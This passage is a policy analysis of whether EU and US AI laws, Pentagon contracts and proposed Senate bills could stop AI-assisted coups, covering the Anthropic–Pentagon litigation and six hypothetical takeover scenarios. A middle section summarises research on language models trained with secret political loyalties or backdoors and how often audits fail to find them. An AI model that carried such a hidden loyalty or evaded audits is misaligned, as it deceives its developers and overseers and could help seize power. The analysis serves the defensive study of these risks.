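| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's conduct inconsistent with its stated fears. The government had threatened to force Anthropic to supply a product that it then called a danger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing "we are very close here". Officials later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin struck down the designation but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters'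 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court read the 2018 law much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive acts of subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

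Some rivals accepted terms closer to what the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, and it kept the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff that he later apologised for. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard a few days before OpenAI's agreement. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

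The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, although MeriTalk reported in the spring that they could use it for other customers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing.

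### Whether contract terms could restrain a coup

Anthropic's restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare cover two important parts of an AI-enabled coup, surveilling opponents and replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons, but leave out much of the rest. A faction could use Claude to plan the arrest of 20 legislators, draft a martial law decree or rank officers by loyalty without breaking either restriction.

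Anthropic also could not have enforced the restrictions during a takeover. Lin found that the restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor alter or shut down a model after delivery. If officers had broken the terms, Anthropic could have sued or refused to supply the next version, but neither would have stopped a coup that took only a day.

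The restrictions could still have had some effect beforehand. A written ban gives an official or a contractor's engineer a reason to object, much as the Korean lawyers did. The appeals court's ruling weakens this effect, because a supplier that insists on a ban now risks losing its Pentagon business. If the Pentagon buys only from companies that accept "all lawful uses", its own lawyers will usually decide what its AI may do. The developer might then also have no duty to assess the risks of a use those lawyers allow, because the state frontier AI laws exclude lawful federal activity and California's also gives way to conflicting federal contracts.

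A serious counterargument comes from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank that supported the government in court. Its attorney Joel Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an executive who could switch off an army's AI might use that power in a coup. But this argument depends on the government's accountability, which a self-coup would end. A narrow ban also gives the executive very little power if the company and the government agree to it before delivery and the company has no remote control over the system.

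Michael's memorandum also raised a form of the concern about secret loyalties, warning that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Replacing Claude with a competitor's model therefore does not remove the risk, and the Pentagon still depends on testing before deployment to find any hidden biases or backdoors.

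### Human rights and data protection law in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member of the Council of Europe, has no general exemption for national security, as Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog. A state may limit some rights, including privacy and free assembly, to protect national security, but only under a law and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. In a war or an emergency that threatens the nation's life, it may suspend more rights, but never the ban on torture. The European Court of Human Rights can review both the limits and the suspensions.

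The convention also bars governments from restricting rights for a hidden purpose. In 2020 the Strasbourg court found that Turkey had broken this rule by detaining Selahattin Demirtaş, an opposition leader held since 2016. The court concluded that the real purpose of his detention was to stifle political debate and called for his immediate release, but Turkey kept him in prison. The same rule could apply to a government that used AI surveillance on its rivals and called it counter-terrorism, but the court would have to establish a motive that the government was hiding.

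A case that followed Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how slowly this protection works. Turkish intelligence used data from the servers of ByLock, a messaging app, to identify tens of thousands of users. Turkish courts treated use of the app as near-conclusive proof of membership of the movement that the government blamed for the coup, and they convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, largely on that evidence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Turkey had convicted him without a proper legal basis and had violated his rights to a fair trial and to free association. By then he had served his sentence, and about 8,500 similar cases were pending before the court. AI would make such lists of suspects much quicker to produce without speeding up the court's review.

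EU data protection law can sometimes apply earlier, because it covers the companies that hold the data. If a security service asks a telephone company for millions of customers' locations, the company needs a legal basis to hand them over, and a regulator can order it to stop. Once a complete dataset is on the service's own computers, it is much harder for the regulator to reach.

Fines have a mixed record even against private companies. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the American company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros for building a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Clearview, which sells to police and security agencies, has disputed the regulators' authority, and they have struggled to collect the money.

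The EU also bars the European Defence Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over strikes on people. This restriction applies before a weapon is built, but governments can still develop such weapons with national funds.

### Who approves and reviews intelligence work

Approval before surveillance begins is the European safeguard most likely to stop an abuse in time. Its strength depends on who gives the approval:

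- In the Netherlands, an independent committee must approve most of the intelligence services' intrusive powers in advance, and its refusal is binding.
- In Britain, a minister signs a warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. In an urgent case the surveillance can start first, and the commissioner decides within three working days.
- In France, the prime minister decides after an opinion from an independent commission. If the prime minister overrides the commission, the highest administrative court reviews the decision, but the prime minister can order surveillance to start immediately in an emergency.

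In 2016, the European Court of Human Rights examined Hungary's system for national-security surveillance, in which the justice minister approved surveillance without any judge's involvement. The court found a violation because a minister is too close to the government to be an independent check. A government planning to entrench itself could easily have obtained the minister's approval.

These systems mostly control how agencies collect data, but AI makes the greatest difference to how they analyse it. An agency might need a warrant to tap a phone but no new approval to have a model search all the data it already holds for people likely to organise a protest. Germany's Constitutional Court partly addressed this in 2023, in a case about police software in Hesse and Hamburg. It held that combining data the police already hold can be a new intrusion on people's rights, and that lawmakers must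 set limits according to how much the software can reveal. By then, Hesse's police had been using Palantir software for several years.

Parliamentary committees generally examine intelligence work after it has happened, and governments can control what the committees publish. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019. Johnson did not clear it for release before the December election, and it was not published until July 2020. Committees also depend on their parliament, and those of Peru's Congress ceased to exist when President Alberto Fujimori dissolved it in 1992.

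## Six routes to power tested against the laws

The AI Act fully covers two of six hypothetical seizures of power, and the state frontier AI laws fully cover none. If nobody dies, deleting the military and federal exclusions would improve the AI Act's coverage of two of the six scenarios but would not improve the state laws' coverage of any.

The cases include the plotters that Davidson and colleagues consider most likely (company leaders, heads of state and military officials), along with an interior minister, an engineer and a US governor:

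1. A general commands a brigade in which drones and ground robots do most of the work. They run specialised control software and recognise people by their faces. The general orders them to seal off parliament and hold the ministers inside.
2. A head of government closes parliament. Soldiers guard the building while an intelligence agency uses a commercial general-purpose model to find legislators who might resist.
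3. An interior minister has the police profile opposition activists for years and prosecute them for minor offences, which helps the ruling party to keep winning elections.
4. An engineer at an AI company secretly trains a model to serve one politician. The company sells the model to the public and to an army.
5. The leaders of an AI company use a model they have never released to hack government networks and blackmail officials until they control the government.
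6. A US governor who has lost an election uses state police, the National Guard and AI surveillance to occupy election offices and stay in power.

Each case is set in 2031, when every duty now in these laws will have taken effect. Nobody dies in any of the cases. For the state laws, the first three plotters are a Pentagon general, the president and the secretary of homeland security.

A law reaches a case if it gives someone a duty that applies before the attempt and covers the danger, and if a regulator outside the plotters' command would receive information about that danger. It partly reaches a case if the duty leaves out much of the danger or the regulator would receive little information. A law that reaches a case, fully or partly, may still fail to stop the attempt.

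### Results under the AI Act

| Plotter | Result | Who has a duty beforehand | What a regulator would see | What limits the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Not reached | Nobody | Nothing | Article 2(3); the control software is too narrow for the model rules |
| Head of government | Partly reached | The model's developer | A risk report that may not mention the agency | Article 2(3) removes the agency's duties |
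| Interior minister | Reached | The software's provider and the police | Register entries, impact assessments, reports on live face recognition | A claim that the work is national security |
| Engineer | Reached | The model's developer | A risk report; the AI Office can also test the model | Nothing, if the public can buy the model too |
| Company leaders | Partly reached | The developer, if it plans to sell the model in the EU | Probably little more than notice that the model exists | The full assessment is due only before a sale |
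| US governor | Not reached | Nobody, for this danger | Nothing | The Act's territorial scope |

The general's armed robots are exclusively military products, so Article 2(3) excludes them from the Act. Using them against parliament is not a defence purpose, so the Act would then apply, but only after the coup had begun.

The head of government's case is less clear-cut, because the developer of the commercial model still has duties. Whether it must consider a self-coup depends on how it reads the code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on systemic risk, lists threats to democratic processes among the examples that developers must draw on. But it also requires that a systemic risk significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that use the model. A self-coup in one small country might do neither.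 However, under the chapter, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if it develops quickly, is hard to reverse and needs only a few people to cause it, all of which fit a self-coup. A careful developer would include the risk, but one that left it out could probably defend the decision.

The engineer's case gets a better result because it falls under "loss of control", one of the four risks that developers must always assess. The European Commission chapter defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names deception as a possible cause. A model that secretly serves a politician fits that definition. If the company had trained the model only for a defence ministry, the result would be disputed.

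The company leaders could exploit the timing of their duties. The code expects companies to plan for models they are developing or using in-house, and to run lighter tests at set points. But the full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market, so leaders who intend to keep the model in-house could postpone it indefinitely. The Commission treats some in-house uses that affect people's rights as equivalent to a sale. Hacking officials would surely affect their rights, but the company would be unlikely to report it.

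The Act does not cover the governor's case because American police are using the AI in the United States. The result for a German state premier who tried the same thing would be similar to the interior minister's, since Germany's states run their own police forces.

### Results under the state frontier AI laws

| Plotter | Result | Who has a duty beforehand | What a regulator would see | What limits the duty |
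|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Not reached | Nobody | Nothing | The control software is not a frontier model |
| President | Not reached | The developer, but not for this danger | Nothing about the agency's use | Harm thresholds, human direction and the lawful-activity exclusion |
| Homeland security secretary | Not reached | The developer, if the software uses a frontier model, but not for this danger | Nothing about the surveillance | Harm thresholds, the single-incident rule and the lawful-activity exclusion |
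| Engineer | Partly reached | The developer | A published security plan and, in Illinois, an audit report | Harm thresholds |
| Company leaders | Partly reached | The developer | Regular summaries of risks from in-house use | Human direction of the model |
| US governor | Not reached | The developer, but not for this danger | Nothing about the police or the Guard | Harm thresholds |

The president's self-coup would fall short of the harm thresholds even if it wiped billions off the stock market. The California text from AGORA and the New York State Senate text both exclude lost share value from property damage, so those losses would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

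The engineer's case is partly covered, because a large developer's safety framework must explain how it protects unreleased model weights from tampering by its own staff. The developer does not have to report tampering that hurts nobody, but it may have to report that a model deceived it, if it notices the deception.

The state laws deal with the company leaders more directly than the AI Act does, because they expressly cover in-house use. California lets a large developer choose any reasonable schedule for its risk summaries as long as it informs the state, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to the schedule. California also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person, which gives staff some protection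 against a chief executive who is part of the plot.

The definition of catastrophic risk still leaves out most of what these leaders would do. A model that obeys its developer's chief executive is not evading the developer's control, and hacking that executives direct has human oversight. The leaders also control the company that writes the summaries.

The laws have another weakness in the governor's case, because the office that receives incident reports in all three states is part of the governor's administration. The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires developers to report incidents to the attorney general, who is elected separately. In New York, the office only has to consider passing reports on to the attorney general. The Illinois arrangement would be much safer if a governor were planning to hold on to power illegally.

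### Deleting the exclusions

The second test removes Article 2(3) from the AI Act and the lawful-activity exclusion from the state laws, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Plotter | AI Act | State laws | What still limits the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Not reached → partly reached | Not reached | No high-risk category for weapons; the frontier threshold |
| Head of government or president | Partly reached → reached | Not reached | The EU treaty; harm thresholds |
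| Interior minister or homeland security secretary | Reached | Not reached | Selective prosecution can comply with the Act; harm thresholds |
| Engineer | Reached | Partly reached | Weak detection methods; harm thresholds |
| Company leaders | Partly reached | Partly reached | No full assessment without a sale; human direction |
| US governor | Not reached | Not reached | Territorial scope; harm thresholds |

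Without the exclusion in Article 2(3), the face recognition in the general's robots would count as high-risk. The army would have to keep logs and normally have two people confirm each match. The Act would impose no comparable duties for the software that steers the robots and fires their weapons, because its list of high-risk uses does not include weapons. Lawmakers had no reason to list weapons they were already excluding, so an Act written without the exclusion might well have included them.

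Deleting the AI Act's national-security exclusion would change the head of government's case most. An agency that profiled people suspected of crimes against the state would probably be doing high-risk police work. It would then have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in a database that the Commission can see. But the treaty article on national security would remain, so the government would argue that the EU had no power to regulate its intelligence agency, and the dispute could last for years.

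The interior minister would lose the option of moving a search to an intelligence agency and calling it national security.

Removing the exclusion changes none of the American results. The laws don't reach the governor's case even though the exclusion never covered state governments, and they likewise wouldn't reach a bloodless federal takeover if the exclusion were removed. The exclusion is never the only obstacle to applying the laws in these six cases.

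The exclusion could matter when a coup might kill many people. If unsupervised drones running a frontier model could kill more than 50 people, the developer must consider that risk when the customer is a governor, but could argue that it need not when the customer is the president. Deleting the exclusion would end that argument, but only for the few coups that cause mass casualties.

Changing the definition of harm would have a much larger effect than deleting the exclusion. If the state laws counted any illegal seizure of power as a catastrophic harm, however it came about, developers would have to assess the governor's, the engineer's and the company leaders' cases. The president's case would then depend on what "lawful" means, and the exclusion would become important. Even so, only developers would have duties, not the army, the police or the National Guard, and regulators would learn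 only what developers knew about their customers.

### Whether tests could find the engineer's secret loyalty

In the engineer's case, the AI Act requires a search that often fails with current methods. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained open models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that inclined them towards such acts. The models did this in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations that did not.

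Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five questioning techniques that did not require access to the models' internals. All five failed when the auditor did not know which politician the model was loyal to, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts. Each rate comes from only 30 attempts, but without the name the success rate was zero for every model and technique.

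An auditor could instead test a list of possible beneficiaries and triggers. With 50 people, 100 triggers and 20 automated conversations for each combination, that would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately long list. A frontier developer could perhaps afford 100,000 conversations, but they would probably reveal nothing if the engineer's politician was not on the list.

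Checking the training data worked better. An AI model rated 100 random samples from each dataset for how concerning they were. When poisoned examples made up 12.5 per cent of the data, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. At about 3 per cent, one of the three samples with the highest rating was poisoned. These numbers are very small, but a single suspicious sample would be enough to start an investigation. The developer is much better placed to run this check than the army, which may never see the training data. A skilled engineer might still disguise the poisoned examples.

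In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses about each model. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs through ordinary conversation and in 58 per cent with the best tool. On the type of model hardest to audit, its average success rate across tools was only 22.2 per cent.

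The investigator was a small model, so a stronger one might do better. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But those teams knew they were in an auditing game, whereas a company's staff may have no particular reason to suspect a colleague.

Examining the weights looks more promising for simple backdoors, in which a secret phrase triggers a particular behaviour. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave an AI a one-page summary of how extra training had changed a small model. The AI flagged 40 of the 47 models with a backdoor and only 7 of the 320 clean ones. But it found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that developers often use to customise a model cheaply. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method and tried to evade it.

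*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another weight-based method, which flagged every backdoor in its tests. It also flagged two of six clean models until the researchers corrected for differences in how the models had been trained. Searching for triggers through conversation alone was far less productive. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the better of two methods found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of its rounds, and for one of the six models neither method found a trigger.

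The two weight-based methods compare an earlier version of a model with a later one. They could help an army check an update from its supplier if the army trusted the earlier version. If the engineer had planted the loyalty during the original training, there might be no clean version to compare.

### Whether coups are a matter for criminal and constitutional law

A fair objection is that this test faults risk-management laws for not preventing coups, which is the job of other laws. The AI Act is mostly product-safety law, and the state laws deal with disasters. Constitutions already forbid coups, and criminal law punishes them with some of its longest sentences. A general willing to risk life in prison will not be deterred by the penalty for skipping an impact assessment. Regulators who had to judge whether a government was legitimate would also become political targets.

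Authorities can also enforce criminal law before a coup is over. In December 2022, German police arrested 25 people on suspicion of belonging to or supporting a group that planned to overthrow the government by force but had not yet attacked anything.

But once a coup is under way, its leaders are usually punished only if it fails. Yoon Suk Yeol received a life sentence in South Korea because his takeover collapsed within hours. In Chile, the junta that seized power in 1973 issued an amnesty in 1978 that covered most crimes since the coup. Its leader, Augusto Pinochet, died in 2006 without a conviction. Peruvian courts first convicted Alberto Fujimori of a crime in 2007, 15 years after his self-coup. Most self-coups by elected leaders succeed, so prosecutors can act promptly in only a minority of cases.

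Criminal law also prevents coups by deterring the people whom plotters need. An officer who might go to prison has a reason to stall, and a recruit who has second thoughts can become a witness. The threat of prison does not deter software, and each job that AI takes over leaves one fewer person who might stall or testify. Criminal law is therefore least able to prevent a coup when AI does most of the work.

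Risk-management duties can apply months earlier, to people who have no part in the plot. A colleague might check the engineer's training data for signs of a secret loyalty, or an outside evaluator might test the model for one before an army buys it. Both would be checking whether the product serves its buyer, which is a normal question for product-safety law and doesn't require them to decide who should govern the country.

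The objection is much more convincing for the general and the head of government. They command the people who would carry out any legal duty placed on the army or the intelligence agency, and could order them to ignore it. In those cases, refusals by soldiers, parliaments and courts would matter more than any risk assessment. For the engineer and the company leaders, criminal law is harder to apply, because prosecutors may not know a crime is under way until someone inspects the model.

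## Proposals for binding duties on security uses, and the case against them

A head of government planning a coup could get around most of the duties reformers propose for military and intelligence AI, because the people enforcing them would work for the government. Many of these duties would be much more effective against a general, an engineer or a company executive.

### A narrower exclusion

The smallest reform would keep Article 2(3) of the AI Act but stop agencies and their suppliers from deciding for themselves whether it applies. Under a necessity test, an agency would have to show that a particular duty would prevent it from doing its security work, and it would then be exempt from that duty alone. A counterintelligence agency, for instance, may need to keep its AI systems out of a register, but it has no obvious need to skip accuracy tests or delete its logs.

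Someone who can read secret files would have to check the agency's claim. In the United States, the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approve national-security wiretaps in secret. In Germany, experienced federal judges on the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022, review surveillance by the foreign intelligence service. A similar body could rule on whole categories of AI use before an agency bought a system, so officers would not have to ask permission for each search.

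The EU could make this change by amending the Act, but a majority of national governments would have to agree, and national governments widened the exclusion in the first place. A single country's parliament could act sooner, since Article 2(3) does not stop it from imposing similar duties on that country's own security services.

Secret courts have a reputation for approving almost everything. The American court rejected about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications in its first three decades, although it made the government change others. Even a lenient court would create a record. An interior minister who wanted to move a search for opposition activists from the police to an intelligence agency would have to give a judge a false reason in writing, signed by officials. That would be a serious obstacle to autocratic entrenchment, but a president attempting a self-coup overnight could start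 the search without applying.

### Model duties for every customer

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models could apply explicitly to a model whose only customer is a defence ministry. The developer would then have to test the model for a secret loyalty before handing it over, and the AI Office would need staff with security clearance to read the results. The change would settle the case where the Act is least clear but would not affect narrow software such as drone-steering programs.

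American states could delete the lawful-activity exclusion and count an illegal seizure of power as a catastrophic harm even if nobody dies. Under the Constitution, states cannot regulate the army itself, but Congress can. A federal law on frontier AI could therefore cover both the developer and the agency that uses the model.

It is unclear what would happen to the exclusion under the federal proposals made so far. Two House members, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees. DLA Piper's account mentions neither an exclusion for federal activity nor a duty to consider how the government might misuse a model. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence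 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. It appears to have no exclusion like California's, and it includes a serious erosion of civil liberties among the harms to look for.

Both proposals would put the executive branch in charge of the checking. A president could tell the Energy Department what to ignore, or appoint officials who would take away an inconvenient auditor's licence. A federal law that also overrode the state laws could leave the country with fewer independent checks than it has now.

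Developers could fairly object that they cannot predict what a ministry will do with a model on a classified network. But they can test whether a model has a hidden loyalty, or whether it will help draw up a list of legislators to arrest, without knowing the ministry's plans. They would finish those tests before delivery, so a later government could not undo them, although it could still retrain the delivered model.

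### Audits and several suppliers

A government can ask for almost anything in a contract, including checks that no regulation requires. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require developers to audit their models for secret loyalties by examining the training data and code as well as the finished model. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company could not control all those systems.

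Congress has started to use the Pentagon's buying power in this way. The defence bill for fiscal year 2026 required the department to develop a standard assessment for the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). In October 2026, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed reporting duties for AI companies with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million. The companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights and training, report sabotage, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

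Gillibrand's earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require contractors to report poisoned training data within 72 hours and backdoors within seven days of discovering them. The defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees in Congress. Unlike the state frontier AI laws, this bill would require contractors to report tampering even if no one was hurt. But contractors can report only what they find, and neither bill specifically requires them to search for secret loyalties.

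The Pentagon already has agreements with eight companies, signed in May, to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". At least three of them, Nvidia, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models, so the agreements probably cover fewer than eight independent models. Suppliers are also not fully independent if they built on the same open model or bought the same training data.

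With more suppliers, a plotter also has more companies where a secret loyalty could be built into a model. A fifth of an army's drones could be enough for a coup if nobody intervened, but the other four-fifths would still be available to stop it. That would not be true if a single model ran them all.

These measures are designed to protect a buyer from its supplier, so they work best when the plotters are an engineer or the leaders of an AI company. They help much less when the buyer is the plotter. An AI system that openly obeys the president in everything has no secret loyalty, so it would pass the audit unless the auditors also tested whether it refused illegal orders.

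### Limits on military AI in the US Senate

Several Democratic senators proposed limits on the Pentagon's AI in 2026. The first, Elissa Slotkin, introduced a bill in March, two weeks after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It would ban the department from using AI to spy on Americans, launch nuclear weapons or kill without human authorisation, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). The defence secretary could personally waive the ban on autonomous killing, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*.

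Gillibrand's bill of 2 June goes furthest. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to track people inside the United States, map their contacts, score them or put them on watchlists, with a few exceptions. It would also ban most autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could field others only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. That approval would expire after three years, and a defence secretary could not waive the need for it.

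The bill's exceptions would still help someone plotting a coup. The Pentagon could use AI on Americans for "force protection or counterintelligence purposes" if it identified a specific, credible threat to its personnel, sites or operations. In Seoul, the officers looking for politicians to arrest belonged to the military's counterintelligence command. The bill also leaves out semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has chosen, so a small, loyal crew could still direct many drones. It applies only to the Defense Department, not to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

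U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* has the broadest ban on paper. It prohibits any use of military AI that violates the Constitution or federal law, and it prohibits tracking anyone's location in the United States without a warrant or other legal authority. It also binds agencies that receive data from the Pentagon. But a later section exempts cyber tools, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from these bans. Read literally, that exemption could cover most of the software an army would use to find its opponents.

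Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that attacks without human supervision until the Pentagon's director of operational testing had certified it. Outside experts or a separate team would first have to attack the system as an enemy might. The president appoints the director and can dismiss them, although the Senate must confirm the replacement. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

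| Bill | Role of Congress | Main weakness in a self-coup |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Receives notice of waivers | The defence secretary can allow autonomous killing |
| Gillibrand | Must approve most autonomous weapons by name | Exceptions for counterintelligence and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Schiff | Receives reports twice a year | The bans may not cover software that isn't a weapon |
| Kelly | Receives reports and classified briefings | The president can replace the test director |

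In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put milder rules into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association says most of the wording comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the draft also includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The draft would write the Pentagon's existing weapons review into law, require records of how weapons select targets and ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other senators' proposals, even though *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) argues that AI developed for the battlefield "must not be turned on U.S. citizens".

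Most of the draft's rules are meant to keep weapons under their commander's control by requiring that people can supervise them, understand them and switch them off. These are sensible precautions against malfunction, but a general attempting a coup would also want robots that followed orders exactly. The target records could help convict the general after the attempt.

*Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the same draft would place robotic forces under a single command led by a four-star general. The Pentagon is already setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command of its own. A single command can train crews and buy equipment more efficiently, but it gives one officer authority over many of the machines that a coup would need. Davidson and colleagues recommend instead that no single person should direct enough military AI to seize power.

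BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon's main objection to new limits is that its own guidelines already forbid AI-driven mass surveillance and autonomous decisions to kill. But guidelines are easy to change. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's amendment would in effect override that order where the order removed human involvement. A president can veto such a bill but cannot cancel it by memorandum once it is law. Congress can also override a veto, as it did when it passed the annual defence bill over Trump's veto in January 2021.

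Congress has not yet passed any of these limits. The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but Senate Democrats blocked it in July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on military technology shared with Israel (Ioanes 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), and lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

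The AI rules have a reasonable chance of surviving, because Republicans accepted them into the committee's starting text. Slotkin told NOTUS that this was "a real sign" of agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). But the provisions that the Arms Control Association describes do not include the strongest safeguard in the bills, congressional approval of individual weapons.

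### Inspectors with security clearance

An independent inspectorate could check things that no company or court sees, such as who can change a military AI system's instructions and whether anyone has switched off its logs. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues more broadly for independent oversight of frontier AI, now that governments regard it as a strategic asset. Inspectors of military systems would need security clearance and a permanent right of entry.

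Their independence would depend on who could dismiss them. American inspectors general investigate their own departments, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term and is much better protected, because only Congress can end that term early.

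Inspectors who worked for the legislature would still depend on the executive for their clearances. Congress could reduce that dependence by giving them access by virtue of their office, as its members have. The usual objection is that giving more people access would raise the risk of leaks, but a few dozen inspectors would add little to the number of people who already know an army's secrets, and they could do most of their work inside the army's buildings.

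A president could lock the inspectors out on the day of a self-coup. The lockout would at least warn officers who were deciding which side to take, though the warning would be more useful a week before troops moved than an hour before.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

All the measures so far depend on people who can be dismissed, bypassed or locked out. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose building the safeguard into the AI itself, arguing that AI agents should obey core parts of criminal and constitutional law even when the people instructing them want otherwise. They call an agent without that limit an AI "henchman", which would break the law for its employer as long as it was likely to succeed.

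O'Keefe and co-authors would treat AI agents as having legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. They think the case for this is strongest in government, where human officials already have a duty to obey the law and the state has powers that no company has. A legislature could forbid agencies to deploy an agent in a sensitive role until tests show that it refuses illegal instructions. In South Korea in 2024, refusals by officers slowed President Yoon. Such a rule would aim to preserve refusals like these if AI did the officers' work.

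Davidson and colleagues propose similar rules, but specifically to prevent coups. Under their rules, AI should follow the law, and government AI should not serve a party's interests. AI that helps to develop other AI should refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. They want developers to train their models to follow these rules, include the rules in contracts with governments, and let several independent groups try to break them.

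Even soldiers and courts often find it hard to judge whether an order is legal, so an AI system that refused every doubtful order would be useless in a war. An enemy could also learn what makes the system refuse and fake those conditions, for example by feeding it false data that makes an ammunition store look like a hospital.

A rule that banned only a short list of domestic acts would avoid much of this problem. An army has little military need for AI that can keep legislators out of their chamber, search for judges to detain, or seize ballots, so a mistaken refusal would rarely cause it to lose a battle. In hard cases, such as when an armed group has occupied parliament, the rule could require approval from the speaker or a court before the AI took part.

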